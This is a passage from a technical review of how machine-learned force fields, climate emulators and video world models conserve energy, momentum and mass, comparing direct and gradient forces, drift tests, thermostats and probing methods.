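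The models that predict forces directly failed all the tests that check whether forces and stresses come from one energy. They scored at most 0.21 on the bond scan, 0.20 on push and response, 0.17 on stress and force, and 0.09 on stress and energy. They scored at least 0.70 on time reversal, as the calculation for the Verlet method suggests. They also had the four lowest scores on the virial theorem. This is independent evidence of a problem, because that test uses a simulation at fixed temperature instead of small displacements.

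*MLIP Arena* reports a related failure to conserve momentum. In simulations of burning hydrogen, the centre of mass drifted by more than 100 ångströms with some direct-force models. Subtracting the net force from every prediction, as ORBv2 does, reduced the drift to about 2.4 ångströms. The other models drifted by about 0.0001 ångströms.

ORB-v3 allows a closer comparison because its direct and gradient versions share most of their network. Using gradient forces raised the score from 0.21 to 0.82 on the bond scan and from 0.13 to 0.42 on push and response. A smooth energy, calculated exactly, would score 1 on both tests, so something other than the source of the forces must account for the remaining shortfall.

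### Precision, scales and tests that are not quite identities

Rounding is one possible cause. For models that run in single precision, Hänseroth and Dreßler have to use displacements about ten times as large, which makes the estimated derivatives less accurate. The median overall score was 0.71 for the 50 single-precision models and 0.91 for the 14 that can run in double precision. However, those 14 all come from the MACE and DPA families, so this comparison can't separate the effect of precision from that of architecture.

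Limited numerical precision does not explain the failure of direct forces. In single precision, the bond scan gives an error of 0.0006 electronvolts per ångström even for the exactly conservative control, which lowers its score by about 1%. A score of 0.21 corresponds to an error of about 0.08, more than 100 times larger. ORB-v3 with gradient forces scores 0.82, which corresponds to an error of about 0.01, so roughness in its learned energy probably contributes as well.

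Rounding has a bigger effect on the rotation test, which uses a much stricter scale. Two sizes of the model MatterSim scored 0.90 and 0.82. Hänseroth and Dreßler place them between built-in and learned symmetry, but *MLIP Arena* lists MatterSim among the models with exact rotational symmetry. A score of 0.90 means a combined error in energy and force of only about 0.0001 in their units, so rounding alone might account for that error.

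The strict scale also affects the ranking. An average force error of 0.01 electronvolts per ångström under rotation gives a score of at most e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. An error of that size is about half the average force error of the best water models that Bigi and colleagues trained, and the water simulations by Langer and colleagues suggest that small rotation errors often do little harm. Yet one such score can greatly lower a model's overall score. PET-OAM-XL has an overall score of 0.11, but the geometric mean of its other thirteen scores is 0.76. The range from 0.95 to 0.01 therefore reflects the chosen scales as much as how the models would perform in a simulation. The individual scores are more informative, and Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend reporting them separately.

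Some of the fourteen tests also include requirements that physics does not impose exactly. The test for flat directions counts any movement with less than 1% of the greatest stiffness as flat. A real cluster could have a movement that soft in addition to its three shifts and three rotations, and the test would then multiply the model's score by 1/e, or 0.368. One version of MACE scored exactly 0.368 on a molybdenum cluster. MACE's built-in symmetry makes the six expected directions flat whatever its weights, so the likely reason is that the test counted a seventh. This undermines Hänseroth and Dreßler's claim that low scores on this test generally mean shifts and rotations meet false resistance.

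The smoothness test has a similar weakness. *MLIP Arena* notes that the true energy curves of some pairs of atoms may have a barrier at intermediate distances, so a second minimum isn't always an error. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues, who proposed the original bond-stretching test, identified artificial features by comparing each curve with quantum-mechanical reference data, so their version is not an identity test.

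The three tests based on thermal equilibrium have exact targets only for infinitely long simulations. With the suite's short simulations, even the Lennard-Jones control scored between 0.90 and 0.99. These tests can expose a badly broken model but can't rank good ones.

### A model with low errors and a failed simulation

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a general model on a narrow task. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a small MACE model, which has built-in symmetry and computes forces as gradients of the energy. They trained it on 572 quantum-mechanical calculations of sulfur atoms moving between empty sites in molybdenum disulfide, using three methods. The first let all the weights change. The second, LoRA, kept the original weights fixed and trained small additional matrices. The third, multi-head replay, also continued training on some of the original data.

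They then simulated a crystal made of rings of eight sulfur atoms, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Each simulation was meant to run for 10,000 steps at 300 kelvin.

| Model | Force error on the task (eV/Å) | Force error on the sulfur crystal (eV/Å) | Overall score | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0.91 | Completed |
| All weights free | 0.055 | 0.501 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
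| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.791 | 0.88 | Completed |
| Multi-head replay | 0.151 | 0.578 | 0.99 | Completed |

All three fine-tuned models reproduced the energy barrier they were trained to predict. The failed model had the lowest force error on that task and the lowest error of the three on the sulfur crystal. But its simulation heated up to 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps and soon produced non-finite coordinates. Conventional error measures did not reveal the problem, but the suite gave the model a very low score in 76 seconds.

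The tests of rotation, reflection, energy conservation and time reversal didn't reveal the failure either. The model passed them all to within numerical precision, because fine-tuning changes only the weights. Most of the evidence of failure came from two other tests. In the three-atom test, the model had acquired a false interaction that didn't fade with distance. In the test of stress and force, the crystal never settled into an energy minimum and its stress rose to an implausibly high value, so the comparison itself meant little. The learned energy function was symmetric and the forces were its exact gradient, but its shape was badly wrong away from the fine-tuning data.

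The evidence comes from one base model, with one simulation of each version, so it doesn't show how often a low score predicts failure. A poor result on a single test can also be a false alarm. The LoRA model had the lowest smoothness score of the four, 0.20, but completed its simulation without trouble.

A high score also does not show that a model is accurate. The Lennard-Jones control scores 0.99 overall, yet Hänseroth and Dreßler call it a poor description of any real material. It treats every pair of atoms separately. Wu and colleagues explain that such formulas generally cannot represent the directional bonds found in many crystals. Silicon crystals depend on these bonds, so a Lennard-Jones simulation of silicon could satisfy every identity and still predict the wrong structure.

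## Long simulations and the drift they reveal

Identity tests check a force model at single structures or over short movements. A drift test runs a long simulation and measures how fast the energy changes.

### How to run a drift test

The simulated atoms have to be isolated so that nothing outside them adds or removes energy. The tester gives them velocities that match some temperature, runs the Verlet method with a fixed time step, and records the kinetic energy plus the potential energy that the model predicts. This total oscillates slightly even for a perfect model, so the tester fits a straight line to it and reports the slope. *ALIGNN 2.0* (Lee, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) and reports the slope in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom per picosecond (1,000 femtoseconds).

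A model that predicts only forces provides no total energy to record, so Bigi and colleagues track the kinetic temperature, T = 2K/(3Nk), where K is the kinetic energy of the N atoms and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is a cruder measure because energy constantly shifts between kinetic and potential forms, making T fluctuate even when the total energy is constant.

For a model with gradient forces, a slope of zero shows only that the learned energy stays constant, not that it is accurate.

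### Heating in liquid water

Bigi and colleagues trained two versions of a network called PET on the same data for liquid water, one with gradient forces and one with direct forces. The average force error was 19 meV per ångström for the gradient version and 25 for the direct version. They also tested three other direct-force models on isolated water. The table compares the heating with λ, which measures how far a model's forces are from being a gradient.

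| Direct-force model | λ | Heating of isolated water |
|---|---|---|
| PET | 0.004 | About 7 kelvin per picosecond |
| ORB-v2 | 0.015 | About 70 kelvin per picosecond |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | Similar to PET |
| SOAP-BPNN | 0.032 | Much faster than the others |

At seven kelvin per picosecond, water at room temperature would warm by 300 kelvin in 43 picoseconds, and many simulations run for a nanosecond or more. With gradient forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. λ is only a rough guide to the heating, since Equiformer has a slightly higher λ than ORB-v2 but heats the water about ten times more slowly.

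The problem also occurs in materials other than water. ORB-v2 and Equiformer gained kinetic energy in simulations of graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, while two models that compute forces as the gradient of a predicted energy stayed stable.

### What a thermostat hides

Many simulations hold the temperature constant instead of the energy. They use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to keep the temperature near a target. This also removes false heat. If the forces heat the system at a rate r and the thermostat corrects deviations over a time τ, the temperature settles roughly rτ above the target. For the direct-force PET model, this estimate gives an excess of 7 kelvin for τ = 1 picosecond and 0.07 kelvin for τ = 0.01 picoseconds. Bigi and colleagues measured 12.8 and 0.1 kelvin. At τ = 0.01 picoseconds, the average temperature is very close to the target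 even though the forces are still adding energy.

The drift is still visible in the heat that the thermostat removes. Adding this heat back to the system's energy gives a total that stays nearly constant for gradient forces. For direct forces, the total changes at the rate at which the false forces supply energy.

The thermostat in this comparison applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately. At a strong setting, τ = 0.01 picoseconds, it made the water molecules diffuse about five times more slowly, so a simulation has to run much longer to sample the same slow movements. The extra simulation time more than cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

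A global thermostat rescales all the velocities together, which disturbs the motion much less. But it controls only the average temperature, and in equilibrium hydrogen and oxygen should each have the same temperature. With a target of 300 kelvin, Bigi and colleagues found:

| Model | All atoms (K) | Hydrogen (K) | Oxygen (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, gradient forces | 300.1 | 299.6 | 301.0 |
| PET, direct forces | 300.3 | 295.6 | 309.9 |
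| ORB-v2, direct forces | 301.0 | 336.2 | 229.5 |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct forces | 309.7 | 265.5 | 399.5 |

In ORB-v2's simulation of water, the hydrogen is too hot and the oxygen is too cold. Water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom, so the average temperature is still almost exactly right, and checking only the average would miss the problem.

They also tried a thermostat that strongly damps fast vibrations but mostly leaves slow movements alone. Earlier researchers had used it successfully to control time-step errors in water. With direct forces, PET settled at 524 kelvin and ORB-v2 at 1,182, while every model with gradient forces stayed within 5 kelvin of the target. Direct forces are least conservative for slow collective movements, which this thermostat hardly affects.

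### Gradient forces every eighth step

A network can output both direct forces and an energy from which a program can compute gradient forces. Bigi and colleagues trained a version of PET to do this. Their program uses the direct forces, which take less computation, at every step. Every eighth step, it also computes the gradient forces and applies eight times the difference between the two. If this difference changes little over eight steps, the atoms receive almost the same total push as they would from gradient forces alone.

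The isolated water no longer heated up, and under the global thermostat hydrogen and oxygen both stayed within measurement error of 300 kelvin. The simulation took about 1.2 times as long as one using only direct forces, while using gradient forces at every step took 1.9 times as long. Correcting only every sixteenth step made the simulation unstable, because the corrections resonated with the fastest vibrations.

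The steps between corrections still use forces that are not a gradient, so they aren't symplectic. The theory of shadow Hamiltonians therefore doesn't cover this scheme, and the evidence that it works comes from simulations.

### Telling the causes apart

Simulations that use gradient forces can also drift if the time step is too long, the learned energy has jumps or kinks, or the program computes the gradient inexactly.

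Repeating the test with a shorter time step helps identify the cause of the drift. Drift from too long a step shrinks quickly, as the Verlet bound suggests for a smooth energy, but drift from directly predicted forces remains, because the false work depends on the path the atoms follow and not on the number of steps along it.

A jump in the learned energy also causes an error that shorter steps can't remove. Suppose the learned energy jumps up by 0.01 when an atom's list of neighbours changes. The forces, computed by differentiating the energy on either side of the jump, don't slow the atoms down to compensate, so the total energy rises by 0.01. At a kink, the energy is continuous and only the force jumps, so shorter steps do reduce the error.

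Maeß, Werner and colleagues (2026) give an example of an inexact gradient in *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations*. Their network applies one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, and the formula for the forces assumes full convergence. Stopping early saves time but makes the forces inconsistent with the energy. In simulations of a small peptide, the temperature drift grew as they loosened the stopping tolerance. Isolated runs stayed stable with about 2.2 applications of the layer per step, and with a strong thermostat 1.2 were enough. But they counted a run as stable if no bond stretched to more than twice its average length, a condition that a simulation with hot hydrogen and cold oxygen could meet.

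### Experiments on smoothness

Fu and colleagues trained versions of their force model eSEN that differed in one design choice at a time. They ran 81 simulations of inorganic materials and 7 of organic molecules, each lasting 100 picoseconds. None of these systems came from the training data. Force errors on ordinary test data are in meV per ångström.

| Change to the model | Force error, materials | Force error, molecules | Energy in long simulations |
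|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 6.4 | Conserved |
| Direct forces | 43.6 | 11.0 | Drifts |
| Limit on the number of neighbours | 44.1 | 6.5 | Drifts |
| No smooth fade at the cutoff | 44.7 | 6.3 | Drifts |
| 512 distance functions instead of 10 | 48.3 | 5.4 | Drifts for materials only |

Atoms farther apart than the cutoff, 6 ångströms here, don't interact directly. By default, eSEN multiplies each message by an envelope, a function that falls smoothly to zero at the cutoff. The distance functions turn each distance into a list of numbers for the network, and using more of them lets the learned energy vary more sharply.

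For materials, the direct-force version drifted even though it had the lowest force error in the table. Removing the envelope or limiting the neighbours barely changed the test errors. Someone choosing a model by test error alone would have no reason to avoid any of these three designs.

Liu and colleagues found a way to keep a neighbour limit without the jumps. The usual method ranks an atom's neighbours by distance and keeps the nearest k. Their version replaces the rank with a smooth count of how many other neighbours are closer:

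rank(j) = Σₘ σ((dⱼ − dₘ)/d₀)

Here dⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and d₀ sets how gradual the step is. Each neighbour's influence fades to zero as its rank approaches k.

On organic molecules, the energy drifted by 19 meV per atom for the version with gradient forces and the usual limit, and by 0.7 meV per atom for the smooth version. Their force errors were almost identical, at 3.01 and 3.02 meV per ångström. The direct-force version had a force error of 4.22 meV per ångström, but its energy drifted by 260 eV per atom, about 10,000 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature.

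However, a smooth model does not necessarily conserve energy. The direct-force version scored better than either gradient version on the group's bond-stretching test. GemNet-T, an older model, had the best smoothness score but drifted by 111 meV per atom. Liu and colleagues reported a strong correlation between smoothness and stability, but they measured it on three versions of one architecture, so it may not hold across different architectures.

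### Under-training or the cutoff

Lee and colleagues disagree with part of this explanation. They conclude that energy conservation depends mainly on how fully a model has been trained, and that a smooth cutoff doesn't help. Their fully trained model, which uses gradient forces, drifted by a few thousandths of a meV per atom per picosecond in silicon. An undertrained version of the same network drifted more than 100 times faster. For comparison, the direct-force PET model gained roughly 2 meV per atom per picosecond in water, assuming half of the added energy became potential energy.

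The two sides agree about neighbour limits. Lee and colleagues also tested a graph that connects each atom to its 12 nearest neighbours within 8 ångströms, and they call the energy jumps this causes fatal to energy conservation. For simulations they recommend a graph with a 5-ångström cutoff, which they say changes smoothly as atoms move, although they describe it as also keeping at most 12 neighbours.

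If their drift tests used that limit, they show little about the effect of the cutoff. A silicon atom has 28 neighbours within 5 ångströms, and the twelfth is about 3.8 ångströms away. The limit would exclude atoms well inside the cutoff, so smoothing the cutoff would make almost no difference. eSEN has no neighbour limit by default, so its cutoff determines which atoms interact.

The limit might also explain which metals drifted. Lee and colleagues found almost no drift in close-packed metals but some in body-centred cubic metals, and they link the difference to force errors. In a close-packed metal, each atom has 12 nearest neighbours and the next are 41% farther away, so the list of 12 rarely changes. In a body-centred cubic metal, each atom has 8 nearest neighbours and 6 more that are only 15% farther away. A limit of 12 leaves out two of those six, and thermal motion keeps changing which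 two. Silicon fits this explanation less well, because the limit also divides a group of equally distant neighbours there, yet the drift was tiny.

Training could still affect drift greatly. Gradient forces from a smooth energy conserve that energy in continuous time even in an untrained network, so poor training must cause drift indirectly, most likely by making the energy surface rougher, with larger jumps or variation too sharp for a one-femtosecond step. Rerunning the under-trained model with a shorter step would help distinguish the two.

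### When direct forces are good enough

Speed is the main argument for direct forces. In a test by Bigi and colleagues with 64 water molecules, PET took 8.6 milliseconds per step with direct forces and 19.4 with gradient forces. Direct forces also made each pass through the training data nearly three times as fast. A model that ends up using gradient forces can still get much of this training speedup. Fu and colleagues trained a model on direct forces first and then switched it to gradient forces, which cut training time by 40% and gave a slightly more accurate model.

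Direct forces can also be adequate for relaxation, which means moving atoms until the forces on them vanish. No heat builds up, because the procedure keeps removing energy. Forces that do net work around a loop could in principle push the atoms around it forever, but the actual result depends on the model. Using a strict stopping rule on structures of liquid water, Bigi and colleagues relaxed 52% with direct forces from PET and 58% with gradient forces. The rate was 9% for ORB-v2 and 83% for a version of MACE.

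In *ADAPT*, Dramko, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a direct-force model specifically for relaxing defects in silicon. Its force error was about 22% lower than that of a MACE model trained on the same data, and training it took about a tenth as much computation. In the workflow they describe, a quantum-mechanical calculation finishes the relaxation, so remaining errors in the model's forces mostly add time. They do not recommend the model for general molecular simulation.

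Vibration calculations are more sensitive to small force errors. They estimate stiffness by moving an atom a short distance and dividing the change in force by that distance. If the change in force is off by 0.001 electronvolts per ångström, the stiffness is off by 0.1 when the atom moves 0.01 ångströms, but by only 0.005 when it moves 0.2 ångströms. By using the larger movement, Fu and colleagues reduced one direct-force model's average error in the highest vibration frequency from 780 to 50 kelvin (they express frequencies in kelvin). With the smaller movement, eSEN's error was 15 kelvin.

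### Mass and moisture in atmosphere simulators

The fluid simulator by Prantl and colleagues conserves momentum exactly by pairing the contributions of its particles. Atmospheric simulators generally use a grid instead, and many correct global totals after each step.

*ACE* is a learned simulator that imitates a conventional climate model in six-hour steps. Its first version had no built-in constraint to conserve dry air or moisture. Dry air neither enters nor leaves the atmosphere on the timescales involved, so its total mass should stay constant. *ACE* (2023) reports that the average surface pressure due to dry air deviated by up to 150 pascals, equivalent to about 15 kilograms of air over every square metre. The moisture budget, which compares the change in atmospheric water with evaporation minus rainfall, was usually wrong by less than 0.1 millimetres per day but at times by 0.4, compared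 with average rainfall of about 3 millimetres per day. The dry-air error did not grow steadily over several years, even without a constraint.

A correction adjusts the state to remove the difference between the new total and the correct one. In *CAMulator* (2025), the layer boundaries are at pressures A + Bp, where p is the surface pressure and A and B are fixed for each boundary. The dry mass therefore splits into a part M_A that doesn't depend on p and a part M_B that is proportional to it. If M₀ is the initial dry mass, multiplying p everywhere by (M₀ − M_A)/M_B restores the total exactly.

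*Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (2025) starts from a correction to the humidity q, the fraction of the air's mass that is water:

q* = 1 − (1 − q)M₀/M₁

Here M₁ is the new dry mass before correction. This formula also restores the total, but it can change the humidity a lot. If the network has lost 0.1% of the dry air, a humidity of 0.010 falls to about 0.009, and a humidity of 0.0005 becomes negative. The paper then modifies the formula.

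Conventional climate models need such corrections too. *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024) describes a physics-based model whose mass can drift significantly over a few decades without one. The program computes the global totals only about once every 24 steps, because this part takes the most computation, but applies the resulting correction at every step.

*ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) is a successor to *ACE* that conserves global dry air and moisture exactly. The team trained it to predict only two steps ahead, then ran it for 81 simulated years, or about 118,000 steps. It remained stable and closely followed the historical temperature trend. But when the team changed sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic.

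### Errors that a correct total can hide

Correcting a total keeps it from drifting, which may prevent a long simulation from wandering into states the network has never seen. But the correction doesn't show where the error occurred. Suppose a simulator divides the atmosphere into 100 equal columns and wrongly adds 1% to the mass of one. The total is then 0.01% too high, and scaling every column down by that amount corrects it. The faulty column is still 0.99% too heavy, and the other 99 are now slightly too light. If the network also removes 1% from another column, the total is already correct, so the correction leaves both errors in place.

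A balanced moisture budget has the same weakness, since it depends only on the difference between evaporation and rainfall. If both were 10% too high, the budget would still balance.

Bigi and colleagues demonstrated this problem by simulating isolated water with direct forces and rescaling all the velocities after each step to keep the total energy constant. This stopped the runaway, but the temperature still moved away from its starting value, and hydrogen and oxygen had different average kinetic energies. The corrected total energy also can't be used to test for drift, because the rescaling holds it constant. If the program records the size of the correction at each step, that still measures the underlying error.

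Another approach is to disturb the simulator in a way that has a known physical effect. Extra carbon dioxide slightly reduces how fast the lower atmosphere radiates heat away. Condensing water vapour supplies much of the heat that replaces this loss, so rainfall should decrease within about ten days, before the oceans have warmed much. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested a version of *ACE* this way in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*. At each step they added the heating that a conventional radiation program calculated for the extra carbon dioxide. Quadrupling the gas heats the lower atmosphere by about 0.1 kelvin per day, equivalent to the heat released by condensing roughly 0.3 millimetres of rain per day.

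The standard network did not respond correctly. It uses information from the whole globe to predict rainfall at each point, and its training data contained no small, uniform heating of the entire planet. Mahesh and colleagues then used the same data to train a version that predicts rainfall at each point from the air above that point and its immediate neighbours. This version closely matched the average changes in rainfall and evaporation in the physics-based model it imitates, but matched their geographical pattern less well. Rainfall over land increased more in the physics-based model, so the learned simulator must have had too small a decrease over the oceans for the two global averages to agree.

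## Conserved quantities inside world models trained on video and trajectories

The simulators described so far take positions, velocities or air pressures as input, so a program can compute momentum, energy or mass directly from their state. A world model trained on video receives only pixels. An encoder network compresses recent frames into a list of numbers called the latent state. A predictor advances the latent state one time step at a time, and in many designs a decoder turns it back into an image. Training doesn't give any of these numbers a fixed physical meaning, so inspecting them won't reveal whether a simulated pendulum has kept its energy. Researchers have to estimate the energy from the latent state or measure it in the generated video.

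### Reading energy from the latent state

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that a researcher fits to predict a known physical quantity from a network's activations (its internal numbers). The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A high score shows that the activations contain information about the quantity, but not that training put it there or that the network conserves the quantity.

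Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, demonstrates the first problem using DreamerV3, a widely used world model. Bao gave pendulum videos to six untrained copies with random weights and searched their latent states for a quantity resembling energy. The correlation with the true energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. Random weights scramble the video but may preserve information about the pendulum's angle and speed, which together determine its energy. If so, a flexible enough formula can recover the energy from the latent states.

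Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show the second problem in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They simulated a cart that has to swing up a pole, used the true state as the latent state, and added noise to the predictor. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, because they read only encoded states and don't test the predictor. But the rollouts became less accurate, and a controller that planned with them did worse at the task.

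Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, view linear probes more favourably, provided the network's weights stay frozen. They probed networks trained to predict simulated gas flows, testing them on conditions outside the training data. In a red supergiant star, which the best network predicted accurately, the probe's estimate of the gas's internal energy had a correlation of 0.91 with the true value. In a supernova, which every network predicted poorly, the correlation was at most about 0.2. Fine-tuning a whole network on the supernova task raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answer during fine-tuning.

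This is good evidence against using fine-tuning to measure what a network already contains. It is weaker evidence that the networks learned physics, because in one of the other gas flows the internal energy per unit volume is 1.5 times the pressure, which was one of the network's inputs.

### Searching for a conserved quantity

Bao also trained three DreamerV3 models on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, without any physical labels, and searched each one for a conserved quantity. The search used the 12 directions in which the latent state varied most and considered every polynomial in them up to degree four, which has 1,819 terms. It scored each candidate C by

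ratio = (average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C)

A perfectly conserved quantity scores 0. Dividing by the total variance excludes a C that is the same for every state. Both variances are quadratic in the polynomial's coefficients, so a standard eigenvalue calculation finds the best candidates.

A low ratio can't distinguish the energy E from E², which is just as constant. The search therefore had a second step, modeled on Hamilton's equations. It combined the eight best candidates into a quantity C whose gradient, multiplied by a fixed antisymmetric matrix, matched the predictor's motion as closely as possible.

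The resulting quantities had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the pendulum's energy, and their variance within a trajectory was about 0.01% of the total. As a control, Bao trained three more models on a damped pendulum. Every damped trajectory ends at the same rest point, so any continuous quantity that stays constant along each trajectory must have the same value everywhere. The search therefore had no nontrivial conserved quantity to find. Its best candidates had correlations below 0.1 with energy, and their variance within a trajectory was 20% to 27% of the total.

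The control shows that the search doesn't produce a conserved quantity from just any data, but not that the predictor conserves one. Bao measured these variances while the model received a real frame at every step. The pendulum in those frames conserves energy, so any accurate readout of energy would stay constant even if the predictor would lose energy when running alone. The search uses the predictor only in its second step, and omitting that step lowered the typical correlation only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.950.

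### Correcting the drift

When the predictor ran without new frames, C began to drift. Bao then corrected the latent state z after every step:

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C/|∇C|²

Here C₀ is the starting value of C, and α is roughly the fraction of the drift that each correction removes. With α = 0.4, the pixel error over 50 steps fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. The same procedure raised the error of the damped models by 0.5%.

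Bao also tried holding 20 random polynomials constant in each model. Across the 60 tests, the median change was a 54% increase in error. This is an easy control to beat, because a random polynomial normally changes as the pendulum swings, and holding it constant interferes with the correct motion. Even so, the energy-like quantity did not clearly beat it in one model. Holding that quantity constant reduced the error by 2.9%, while 7 of the 20 random constraints also reduced it, the best by 21.9%. Bao has no explanation for this.

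The improvement might also be smaller on new videos, because Bao used the same 52 videos to find C and to test the correction. The results suggest that energy drift contributes to the rollout error, but the gain was small, so most of the error probably had other causes, such as the pendulum reaching the right angles at the wrong times.

### Changing the energy inside the network

A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a quantity is to change that quantity inside the network and see what happens to the output. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, do this with an interchange intervention:

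1. Fit a linear probe for energy. Its weights, scaled to length one, define a direction û among the activations.
2. Choose a state and a second state, the donor, that has a different energy.
3. Run the network on the first state, but replace its activations h with h + û(û·h_donor − û·h). This copies the donor's value along û and leaves everything else alone.
4. Finish the prediction and record the change in a chosen output.

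τ is the correlation, over many pairs of states, between the change in the output and the difference in energy. If the output follows the donor's energy, τ is close to 1. Copying along a random direction should give a τ near zero.

For a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state, the probe's R² was 1.00, but τ was −0.01. To check that the intervention could detect an effect, they trained a small extra readout on the same frozen activations to predict the pendulum's greatest angle, which depends only on its energy. For this readout, the same intervention gave a τ of 0.97. Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that another group trained on fluid flows and similar problems, showed a similar pattern. A probe recovered the flow's kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but τ was 0.06 for the network's own prediction and 0.85 for an extra readout.

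Liao and Cao conclude that these networks represent energy but do not use it to predict the next state. That is plausible, because the pendulum's angle and angular velocity already determine its next state. A network that doesn't use energy to make predictions can still conserve it. For example, the network that rotates the spring's state through a learned angle conserves energy exactly without having to compute it.

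However, a τ near zero is weak evidence that a network ignores energy. Extra energy makes a pendulum swing faster in its current direction, so its angular velocity becomes more positive on one swing and more negative on the next. These changes cancel across a balanced set of states, so τ can be zero even if the network responds strongly to energy. This is consistent with Liao and Cao's rule, which predicts a τ near zero whenever a quantity has no linear relationship to the outputs. A better test would compare the energy of the predicted state with the donor's energy.

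Linear momentum causes the opposite problem. It is a weighted sum of the velocities the network outputs, so changing it shifts the output directly. Liao and Cao treat it as confounded. They report a τ of −0.69 for two masses on a spring, but elsewhere give −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation.

They also related the intervention to accuracy outside the training distribution by comparing twelve models on a separate task that a network could solve by a misleading shortcut. All twelve had a probe R² of 1.00, but the six that relied on the shortcut had an accuracy of 0.14 on new data, while the other six scored 1.00. The gap between τ for the extra readout and τ for the model's own output was about −0.13 in the first group and 0.66 in the second, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. The intervention can therefore reveal a difference that probes miss. However, any measure that separates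 two tight groups will produce a high correlation, so the 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The experiment also didn't test whether τ predicts energy drift in a rollout.

### A symplectic latent space

*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) builds Hamiltonian structure into the latent space instead of searching for it afterwards. The LeHami model has no decoder and learns to predict the latent states of future frames, a design known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture.

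The encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers q, and a fixed formula estimates their rate of change, p, from the last four frames. Another network learns an energy T(p) + V(q, u), where u is an action such as a motor command. The predictor then uses this energy to take one Verlet step. The step is exactly symplectic for any network weights and any action, as long as the action is held fixed during the step.

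LeHami is meant to stop long rollouts from collapsing. If an ordinary predictor shrinks the distances between latent states by 1% per step, they shrink by 8% over the eight steps used in training but by 39% over 50 steps, so rollouts from different starting frames become increasingly alike. LeHami preserves volume in the latent space, so it cannot shrink distances in every direction at once or draw all nearby states to a single rest point. It also never makes two different latent states identical, although they can come very close.

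This guarantee covers the whole latent space, but the data occupy only a thin surface within it, which can shrink if the space around it stretches. For a cart with a swinging pole, small patches of the surface ended up with 58% of the area they should have had.

On a frictionless pendulum, LeHami's average angle error after 30 steps was 0.46 radians. Two ordinary predictors given the same latent states had errors of 1.07 and 1.15, hardly better than the 1.20 from always predicting the mean. A version of LeHami with explicit Euler steps had an error of 1.29. The choice of integrator therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symplecticity, because explicit Euler is also very inaccurate. An accurate but non-symplectic integrator, such as RK4, would have been a more informative comparison.

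LeHami predicted positions better than both ordinary predictors over long rollouts in four of five simulated systems. In the fifth, two bodies in orbit, its error was almost three times that of the better ordinary predictor. A competing model with its own three-frame encoder was more accurate than LeHami in four of the five systems. LeHami did not improve planning. Strong friction would be a problem for it because friction shrinks phase-space volume.

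### From latent energy to physical energy

Yalovetzky and colleagues state that nothing in training ties LeHami's learned energy to the physical energy, and the two energies didn't match in the two-body system. A Hamiltonian network trained on measured positions and momenta at least has a state with a known meaning, whereas LeHami's coordinates are whatever its encoder learns.

Suppose an encoder maps the spring's state (q, p) to the latent state (q, 2p), and the predictor rotates latent states around the origin. The predictor conserves the latent energy exactly, but in physical coordinates that energy is (q² + 4p²)/2, the same wrong function as in the earlier example of a Hamiltonian network. If the block starts at rest at q = 1, its physical energy again falls from ½ to ⅛ within a quarter turn.

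The predictor has to match the encoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express this as a condition. Let f be the true motion over one step, r the map from physical states to latent states, and f̂ the predictor. Leaving out actions, the condition is

f̂(r(s)) = r(f(s))

for every state s. In other words, encoding and then predicting must give the same result as waiting one step and then encoding. If this holds and the predictor conserves a latent quantity C, then

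C(r(f(s))) = C(f̂(r(s))) = C(r(s))

so C(r(s)) is also conserved by the real system. It might still be trivial, because an encoder that gives every frame the same latent state meets the condition too. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also require different physical states to have different latent states. Even then, C could be a conserved quantity other than energy.

If the model outputs video, the decoder needs checking as well. Suppose the latent motion is perfect, but the decoder draws the block 10% too far from its rest point whenever it moves to the right. The energy measured from the video is then 21% too high for half of every cycle, while the latent energy stays constant.

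To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare the latent states in a rollout with those the encoder computes from the actual later frames. The score is an R², so 100% means perfect agreement. These are the results for the cart and pole after ten steps:

| World model | Trained on the true state | Trained on video frames |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
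| LeWM | 100% | 97% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can control a system well even when their latent rollouts are inaccurate, so success at a task is poor evidence that the predictor is accurate. Video is difficult partly because a single frame doesn't show velocity. The models trained on frames encoded velocities less accurately than positions, which is a particular problem for checking energy because kinetic energy depends on velocity.

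### Measuring momentum and energy in generated video

Testing the output avoids having to interpret the latent variables, but motion that looks accurate may not conserve energy, as the diffusion rollouts by Bukowski and colleagues showed. In absolute terms, though, their pendulum's energy fluctuated by only about 0.2% of the range of energies in the data.

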